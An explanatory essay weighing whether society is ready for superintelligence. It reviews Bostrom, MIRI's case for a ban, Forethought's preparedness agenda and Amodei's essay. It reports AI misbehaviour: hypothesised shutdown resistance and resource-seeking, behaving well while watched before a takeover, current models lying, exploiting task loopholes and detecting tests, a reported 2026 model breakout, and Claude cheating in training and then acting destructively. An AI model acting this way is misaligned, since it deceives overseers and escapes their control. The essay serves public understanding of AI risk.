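# Is Society Prepared for Superintelligence? The Argument, the Evidence and What Readiness Would Take

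## What it means to say society is not ready for superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026, nobody has built it. In 1965, the mathematician Irving Good suggested that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, a runaway process now called an intelligence explosion. Since 2014, writers have warned in a string of popular books and essays that governments, companies and the public are not ready for such machines. This warning is hard to test because "ready" can mean several things and writers do not always say which danger they mean.

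Today's systems are highly capable but fall short of superintelligence. The strongest AI models of December 2026 work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was proved using AI. Models write most of the code at the leading frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models of their time) and do a growing share of the research there. More than a billion people use AI. The models also still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading medical advice. No combination of current methods removes such failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines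 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. The stage before superintelligence is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

### The best-known statements of the claim

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most famous version of this claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He likened humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb" and wrote that people are "not ready now" for superintelligence and would not be ready for many years. The Financial Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2016) that the book had reached the New York Times bestseller list and that Bill Gates had recommended it.

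A sensible child with a bomb would put it down and fetch an adult, but Bostrom imagines many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult in sight. The caution of most of them does not help if one is careless. The book opens with a fable about the same problem, in which a flock of sparrows sets off to find an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl that will help with the nests. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. The elder answers that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the few birds who stay behind to work on taming soon find that it is difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom is partly sympathetic to the flock, because some kinds of preparation are very hard to do before what you are preparing for exists.

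In a May 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply "call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", they argued, yet that was more or less how the world was treating AI. As evidence, they said there was little serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and they named four.

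Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, described a race between the "growing power of technology" and the "growing wisdom" with which people manage it. Wisdom could once lag behind, he argued, because people learned from accidents. They invented fire and then fire extinguishers, cars and then seat belts. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, the first serious mistake might be the last, so the wisdom has to come beforehand. Tegmark returned to the theme in *Life 3.0* (2017). The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar contrast central to *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's whole future. He wrote that humanity's wisdom "lags dangerously behind" its power, and that we lack the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which we could never recover. Ord also quotes a sitting US president to the same effect: "Technological progress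 without an equivalent progress in human institutions can doom us."

These passages, which people tend to cite together, describe different problems. The alien message is about neglect, which more researchers and more money would do much to fix. Money would help Bostrom's children much less, because they need somebody with the authority to take the bomb away from all of them at once. Tegmark's race is about relative speed, which leaves open whether to gain wisdom faster or slow the technology. In an interview with The World (2017), Tegmark rejected slowing it, saying that stopping technology was impossible and that the aim should be to win the race. By contrast, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it.

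### The claim as an argument

Stripped of bombs, owls and aliens, the warning comes to five premises:

1. AI far more capable than people may come within years.
2. It could cause severe harm, some of it perhaps irreversible.
3. Preventing or absorbing that harm takes specific abilities.
4. Governments, companies and publics lack those abilities now.
5. At their normal pace they will not gain them in time.

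If all five premises hold, the harm may well arrive before society has the means to deal with it. The first two premises are about the technology and the other three are about society, and someone can accept either group without the other.

The early arguments for preparing did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that he was not assuming a breakthrough was near and that the intelligence explosion might be many decades away. The case for starting early was that controlling such a system looked hard enough to justify it. Many forecasts have since moved from decades to years, though forecasters still disagree widely. A shorter interval makes it less likely that institutions will be ready in time. However, researchers now have powerful systems to study, which they lacked in 2014, whereas the sparrows in Bostrom's fable had to work out how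 to tame an owl without one to practise on.

Much of the argument's force comes from the claim that failure would be irreversible. Bostrom argues that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals, so "we will only get one chance". If a first failure is survivable, people may still be able to learn from it, as they have from other accidents. People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger. Bostrom discusses the callous-sounding argument that one should welcome small disasters because they work like a vaccination, but he declines to endorse it. The case for preparing in advance is strongest for harms that people would not survive the first time, and weaker for harms that arrive in small doses.

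Preparedness, or readiness, means having, before a hazard arrives, the knowledge, authority, people and plans to prevent it or respond to it. A society can have some of these and lack others. A ministry can know all about a danger but have no legal power to inspect the company creating it. A company can have a good safety framework, meaning published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them, but too few staff to run the tests before a launch date. "Institution" here means any lasting body or set of rules through which a society acts, including courts, schools and statutes.

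Whether institutions lack these abilities is a question of fact, and the answer can change over time. The four scientists' evidence from 2014 was already dated by January 2016, when Tegmark wrote that research on keeping AI beneficial had gone mainstream, with many millions of dollars in funding. By February 2026, more than 100 experts had contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). These developments don't prove that anyone is ready, but they make a quotation from 2014 poor evidence about readiness in 2026.

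The pessimism comes mainly from the premise about pace, which can be held for two different reasons. One is that the technology may speed up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of challenges arriving "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. The other is that preparation tends to start late even when the technology moves slowly. Bostrom describes an argument that he traces to the engineer Eric Drexler's writings on nanotechnology: reducing a great risk takes a period of serious preparation, serious preparation begins only once broad sectors of society take the prospect seriously, and they do so only once a large research effort is under way. Drexler concluded that the research should therefore begin early. One can reject that conclusion and still find the middle steps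 believable. Tegmark adds that people often see a danger and fail to act because each has an incentive to do something else, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated, as with overfishing.

Writers disagree about whether institutions need to move faster than "their normal pace" and whether doing so would be enough. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks institutions are behind but could catch up with a deliberate effort. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no feasible effort would be enough and want a global ban. Other writers expect diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use, to be slow enough for institutions to adapt without speeding up.

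#### What follows if the argument is right

Being unready is not in itself a reason for a society to wait. Waiting helps only if people become readier in the meantime, and it also does harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

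The simplest model in that paper assumes that people alive today have on average 40 years left. It also assumes that a superintelligence which does what people want would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below roughly 97 per cent.

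That startling threshold assumes that the choice is now or never. If the model allows for delay, with safety research lowering the risk over time, waiting is often better. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and in many settings the model favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The calculation also counts only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but Ord and others think their interests are what make extinction so much worse than a very large number of deaths. The 2014 book had already observed that concern for existing people favours speed, so the later paper takes up one side of an old trade-off more than it reverses a position. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to the paper, Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery comparison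 does not require anyone to be ready, so one can believe both that we are not ready and that we should go ahead fairly soon.

### The four dangers people usually mean

Writers who say society is unready for superintelligence mostly have one or more of four dangers in mind.

**Loss of control** is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. This is the danger in Bostrom's book. The system does not have to be malicious, and Tegmark's example is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told The World that HAL's trouble was "competence and misaligned goals". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A milder form of the problem is already familiar. Inside Privacy notes that when agents work with more autonomy, people have less chance to step in before an ordinary error does damage.

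**Concentration of power** is almost the opposite worry. The AI obeys, and a small group uses it to gain a hold over an economy, an army or a state that others cannot easily undo. Hawking and three co-authors wrote in 2014 that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term effect on whether anyone can. Progress against one danger can make the other worse, since a perfectly obedient system obeys whoever controls it. Some precautions are also much easier to take early. Bostrom proposed a "windfall clause", under which a firm would promise to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs a firm almost nothing while such profits are a remote prospect. Forethought similarly considers agreements to share power feasible only before an intelligence explosion.

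In an **AI-aided biological attack**, a person or group uses AI to make or spread a disease when they could not have done so without it. The International AI Safety Report, in Inside Privacy's summary, finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases real-world risk, because producing such weapons involves practical obstacles that AI's advice does not remove. In an **AI-aided cyberattack**, AI finds weaknesses in software and helps someone exploit them, perhaps in a hospital network or a power grid. Much of the knowledge that helps attackers in both cases also helps doctors or defenders, so a blanket restriction takes it away from everyone.

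Neither kind of attack needs superintelligence. Because a model well short of it could be enough, these two dangers could arrive first, and evidence about them is easier to get. A country could therefore be badly unprepared for AI even if superintelligence never came. Loss of control in Bostrom's sense, however, does depend on a system that can outwit the people trying to stop it.

### Three ways of being unprepared

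A society can be unable to prevent a harm, unable to respond once it has begun, or unable to absorb the damage and recover. This division comes from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which describes three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. For most purposes, it is more useful to define resilience broadly, as the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its cause. Tegmark's everyday examples roughly fit these layers: driving schools help prevent crashes, fire extinguishers put out fires that have started, and airbags protect people when a crash happens.

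A country can be prepared to respond to an attack and absorb the damage, yet be unprepared to prevent it. One of the paper's own examples is a terrorist group releasing an engineered virus. A country might have laboratories that can identify a new pathogen in days, factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, stores of masks and food, and spare hospital beds. It would then be well placed to respond and to absorb the damage. But if it had no rule requiring companies to check who orders synthetic DNA, and no way of knowing whether an AI model was helping the attackers, it could do almost nothing to prevent the attack.

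The distinction matters for policy because a government that can do little about prevention can still cut the risk a great deal. The chance of the worst outcome is the chance that prevention fails, times the chance that response then fails, times the chance that society cannot absorb what follows. With invented figures of 10, 50 and 20 per cent, the result is 1 per cent, and halving any one of the three halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significantly on all three layers.

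That advice is harder to defend for loss of control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that to do global damage, a harmful process must either impede the response or have so much momentum that people can't stop it. On Bostrom's account, a hostile superintelligence would deliberately impede the response. The second and third figures in the multiplication would then be close to 100 per cent, and safety would depend on prevention. He adds that the faster AI goes from human-level to superhuman, the less opportunity people have to adjust during the transition. Someone who expects a slower rise, with weaker systems failing first, has more reason to invest in response.

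Responding in that case depends heavily on hearing about the failure. Companies often use a model themselves before they release it (internal deployment), and a government cannot react to an accident at that stage if nobody tells it. One way to keep governments informed is incident reporting, a duty or practice of telling authorities when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Concentration of power poses a different problem, because a powerful group might capture the courts, elections and newspapers that would have to respond.

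The ability to absorb damage matters more against attacks. The International AI Safety Report gives it a large role, calling for stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to novel threats, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Some of these measures would be useful whether or not forecasts about AI are right. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can continue treating patients after a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

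## The view that no society could be ready, so superintelligence should not be built

Some people who accept the warning think offline hospital records and better-staffed ministries would make no difference. They believe a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, however well prepared its makers were, and conclude that the only real preparation is to stop anyone from building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues, 2025), written independently of the book, gives much the same reasoning in more technical terms.

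MIRI thinks that safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but that learning how to build it could take several generations of researchers and the world probably doesn't have that long. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

### Why preparation would fail

The argument starts from how developers make AI. Engineers write a learning algorithm, which then adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. MIRI describes models made this way as "grown" rather than designed. A programmer can look for the faulty line when ordinary software misbehaves, but the developers of a chatbot that threatened a New York Times reporter had no such line to find. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*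 (2026) that Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that we understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models.

Training also acts directly on a model's behaviour and only indirectly on its aims. Many different aims can produce the same good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour later. MIRI's main analogy is natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants and ended up with people who like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer does not share the trainer's wish to stay alive. MIRI distinguishes choosing the right goal for a system (outer alignment) from getting any chosen goal into it (inner alignment). It considers inner alignment so far from solved that developers can't yet give a system even a badly chosen goal.

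A wrong goal would matter more in a system that doesn't give up easily. Companies are trying hard to build such systems, because long tasks in an unpredictable world require working around obstacles. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics freely but always plays to win. For a system like that acting in the world, a person who might switch it off is another obstacle, and money, computers and energy are useful for almost any goal. It would therefore have reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources, even without malice or a fear of death.

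MIRI expects people to lose a contest with a superintelligence. As a minimum, it asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal, and so do about 200 years of thinking every week. Their experiments would not speed up as much, just as a car that was 100 times faster would not let you do the shopping 100 times faster. MIRI still expects such a nation to beat ours, for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century.

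On this view, the first attempt therefore has to succeed. Developers get today's models to behave through trial and error, which works while failures are survivable. But testing can't settle how a system will act once it is able to take over, because every earlier test happens when it is not. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. Even people who aren't very intelligent can work out that they should behave until they have a real opportunity.

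Institutions, like engineers, learn mostly from things that have gone wrong, so the problem that rules out trial and error in the laboratory also rules it out in government. Even a ministry with ample staff and legal powers would have to know that an alignment method worked before anyone had tried it on a superintelligence. MIRI does not think a well-funded crash programme would help either, because too few people could run it. They would have to tell sound proposals from lethal ones, and might have to reject them all, while the people making the proposals had strong incentives to lie to themselves and to regulators about their own ideas.

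Some of these steps are better supported than others. Few people dispute that developers train models without fully understanding them. The argument depends much more on the claim that training will leave a superintelligence with a persistent goal that its makers did not intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, notes that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. This behavior shows that training is unreliable, but not that it produces hidden long-term aims. The analogy with evolution is also loose, because developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect their results and revise their methods.

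The 90 per cent figure is an unusually high judgement. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky and Soares had justified their book's title. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, and thought anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, found its claims credible. He hoped they were wrong but could not see how to refute them.

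The most damaging criticism was about the book's evidence. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors were sincere but had failed to make a scientific case. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the book deeply flawed in the Times Literary Supplement. He agreed that the situation was worrying, but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". Clara Collier's review in Asterisk is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity with the subject, because the magazine comes out of effective altruism, a movement in which many people take AI risk seriously. She thought the book was less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with premises it never fully explained.

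Others doubted the timing or the remedy. Ian Leslie, in The Observer, was not convinced that superintelligence was imminent or would probably end humanity. Steven Levy, in Wired, found the proposals for averting disaster even less likely than the disaster. Grace Byron, in The Washington Post, considered the book a polemic with vague instructions. The complaint about vagueness fits the printed book better than the long draft treaty on its website.

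### What the holders want instead

The demand with the widest support is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The more than 50,000 early signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By late July 2026, the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both signed it.

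People can sign the statement without agreeing with MIRI. The accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security among the concerns, with extinction last. The statement also does not specify who would enforce a prohibition or how.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed banning any AI system that took more than an agreed amount of computation to develop. In August 2026, Tolga Bilge and Miotti argued in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that the companies aiming for superintelligence cannot control even their current models. A month later, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Time, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

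MIRI's own proposals are the most detailed. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would instead create an international agency open to every state, with a 15-seat council. The main terms are similar:

- **Training.** No one may train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are subject to advance review and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
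- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to sit in a monitored facility. The book's draft gives countries 120 days to find and register them all.
- **Research.** Governments prohibit work on better methods for general AI, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.
- **Enforcement.** Members start with diplomacy and sanctions against anyone who breaks the rules, and can escalate to disrupting the project.

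Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the upper one. That is too slow to be much use for cheating. The research ban is there because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run at the lower threshold would match what a run at the upper threshold can achieve today.

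Limits on computation are a crude substitute for limits on ability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The book's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which an inspector cannot test for. Legislators have run into the same difficulty. Bills in the US and the UK would ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Del Schlangen objected in Reason (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would outlaw. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's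 *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

If a ban is not yet achievable, MIRI's first priority is an "off switch". Governments would track AI hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and decide in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes the off switch will appeal to people who would never support a ban, since it would also help with lesser accidents.

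### Weaker systems may fail first

Models too weak to take over anything have already deceived their users, and in July 2026 such models broke out of OpenAI's systems and into those of another company, Hugging Face. According to this objection, each failure gives regulators and companies practice, and they will have had years of it by the time a really dangerous system arrives.

MIRI replies that practice with systems that have no real chance of taking over gives little evidence about a system that does. The warnings are also easy to misread, because the first models to attempt deception are bad at it, and observers conclude that deception is not much of a threat. Training a model to stop showing suspicious reasoning may only hide the reasoning. Bilge and Miotti add that tests can show that a dangerous ability exists but not that it is absent, and that models increasingly detect when they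 are being tested. Testing can itself be dangerous, since testing an agent means running it with access to a computer.

Some system must be the first that could succeed in taking over. How much earlier failures help depends on how much that system differs from the one before it. The last harmless system may be a good guide to the first harmful one if abilities rise in small steps, with time to study each one, but may not be if they jump. MIRI expects a jump, partly because AI can speed up AI research and because of cases like the board game Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within a year. But Go is a narrow game with a clear score, so a jump there is weak evidence of one everywhere else.

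People who hold this view need governments to become frightened enough to stop development, and small but visible accidents with weaker systems are one of the likelier ways for that to happen. So they cannot consistently claim that institutions learn nothing from weaker systems. They have to argue that institutions could learn to stop in time but could not learn to control superintelligence.

### Whether a ban asks too much of institutions

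The other objection is that governments too slow and divided to manage superintelligence would also struggle to run a worldwide prohibition for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US–Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. They also accept that the political will does not yet exist. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

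People who hold this view answer that stopping superintelligence is easier than controlling it, because an inspector can count chips without understanding how an AI thinks. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. Self-interest should help too, because on MIRI's account no country would own a superintelligence, and the country that built one would die with everyone else. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the open question is whether world leaders will come to believe this. They think stopping is realistic if leaders do, though it would still take monitoring and strict enforcement. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building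 and adding the harder terms as support grows.

This is a good answer for chips but a weaker one for research. Enforcing the research ban would mean checking what thousands or tens of thousands of skilled people are working on, in every country, through interviews, informants and intelligence services. One big discovery could undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. They concede that an approach needing far fewer chips would defeat the agreement.

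Timing is another problem. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They wanted the halt to come before AI could do much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is much more intrusive. By December 2026, models were doing a growing share of that research.

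A ban would also not remove the need for capable institutions later. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solved alignment problems and a single, globally monitored development project. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting attack. Somebody would have to create one that could, and a long halt would at least allow time to do it.

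Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a repressive government could also use the monitoring. They think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence.

Whether a ban is worth these drawbacks depends heavily on how likely extinction is without one. If the chance is 90 per cent, a ban that will probably fail may still be the best choice. Scher and colleagues think 10 per cent would be enough to justify a ban, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. But at 10 per cent, measures that halve the risk and have fewer drawbacks become serious alternatives. In Bostrom's simplest model, where superintelligence is built now or never, people alive today would gain life expectancy by going ahead at those odds. Supporters of a ban reject that now-or-never choice, because a halt is meant to make a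 later attempt safer.

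## The view that institutions are behind but can be made ready

Many people who think society is unready for superintelligence do not want to ban it. They think developers have a reasonable chance of aligning it, and they worry more that the institutions around it will be too slow. They want to start work on those institutions now.

The fullest version of this view is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research group Forethought in March 2025. They think that even a well-aligned AI would leave people with hard decisions about weapons, power and law, and very little time to make them. They therefore reject the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that either alignment fails and humanity loses control for good, or it succeeds and the AI solves every other problem.

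### Why a century of change might fit into a decade

The forecast starts with how much research AI systems could do. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI "researchers" the world could run at once about 25-fold each year. That is growth of 2,400 per cent, about 600 times the annual growth in human research effort of about 4 per cent.

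This hardly matters while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But once AI contributes about as much as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps well within one, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

Adding researchers does not increase progress proportionally, because the easy discoveries run out and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or slightly less than a doubling each year. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own improvement, research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. Because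 nobody can speed up experiments and drug trials as much as thinking, MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still only about a thousandth of the growth in the conservative scenario.

Faster technological progress would be a problem because people would not speed up with it. If everything in history had happened ten times faster, including people's thoughts and conversations, events would have turned out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrived on its actual dates but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

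They also apply a tenfold compression to the Cuban missile crisis. Its thirteen days become about 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The example is not a literal forecast, since faster weapons research would not have made the diplomats talk faster. Faster research would be more likely to bring crises closer together, over weapons that nobody had had time to understand. On the same compressed calendar, the first atomic bomb test comes only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

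Rules cause some institutional delays. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which Forethought suggests may be part of the reason the agency's meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. A government can change a rule like that quickly if somebody has noticed it beforehand, but it can do little about how long a cabinet takes to understand a new weapon.

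### What can be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the name "grand challenges" to the developments that could shape the future for good or ill. An obvious reply is that people should work on alignment and leave the rest to the aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and nanotechnology will probably come late enough to wait. But a problem cannot wait if it arrives before an AI that could solve it, or if the chance to act closes before then. Most of their list fails on one count or the other:

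| Challenge | Example | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own push people out of power | Arrives early |
| Highly destructive technology | Engineered diseases, or swarms of armed drones the size of insects | Arrives early |
| Damage to public reasoning | Tireless, personally tailored persuasion for false claims | Arrives early |
| Concentration of power | A ruler has a robot army that never refuses an order | Arrives early, and the chance to act closes early |
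| Lock-in of values | A regime builds its ideology into AI officials whose loyalty never wavers | Chance closes early |
| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs that may have feelings and have no legal protection | Chance closes early |
| Space | The first country to exploit the solar system's resources gains a permanent lead | Chance closes early |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that cut corners on safety pull ahead of those that do not | Chance closes early |

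They add two less tidy items: failing to share the enormous wealth that AI could bring, and developments that nobody has thought of yet.

Concentration of power is an example of a problem that can arrive before superintelligence is available to help solve it. A group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. The group would then control superintelligence when it came, and nobody else could use it to restore the old constitution.

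The United States and China might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows which will build it first, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign, so the opportunity for a deal can be lost. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the winner keep its word would be very challenging. They suggest that AI could help, which leaves part of the problem until later.

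Many of the suggestions for preparing now are modest. In 2025, officials doing sensitive work in the US and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public, so governments could fix their purchasing rules and start training staff. Governments could also agree in advance on a trigger for emergency plans, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, because each advance may otherwise look too small to act on. A stranger suggestion, which supporters of a ban would presumably oppose, is to start the intelligence explosion sooner, so that it spreads over more years and its fastest period is less frantic.

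### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture of a compressed century but gives more attention to the next few years. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), asks readers to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. He gives five answers, with remedies for each:

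1. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Companies should train models to have a stable good character, study their inner workings, monitor them in use and publish what goes wrong, and laws should require the less careful companies to be open as well.
2. Terrorists or disturbed individuals might hire its geniuses. Companies should block help with biological weapons, and governments should require firms that make DNA to order to screen what customers ask for.
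3. A government or company might use it to seize power. Democracies should refuse to sell advanced chips to China, build up their own AI defences, and outlaw AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda at home.
4. It might wreck the economy by working peacefully. Amodei thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he wants better data, higher taxes on the very rich and much more philanthropy.
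5. It might change life so fast that people cannot cope, for instance by altering human biology or leaving people without a sense of purpose. Here he has few remedies beyond asking AI for help.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies are more specific than most. On DNA screening, for example, Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

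He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how training shapes a model's aims. He thinks they and others have mistaken a plausible story about incentives for a proof. In Anthropic's research, models seem to pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than a single goal that they pursue above everything else. He still finds the models alarmingly unpredictable. In one experiment, researchers told Claude, Anthropic's model, not to cheat in training tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers stopped this by instead telling it to cheat whenever it could, and explaining that this would help them understand the tasks.

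This is decent evidence that developers can repair a fault they have found, sometimes by unusual methods. It is less reassuring about the faults they miss, and Amodei reports that another version of Claude could sometimes tell when it was being tested. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one missed fault is enough to cause catastrophe, better ministries and fairer taxes will not help. This view therefore depends on alignment being difficult but manageable.

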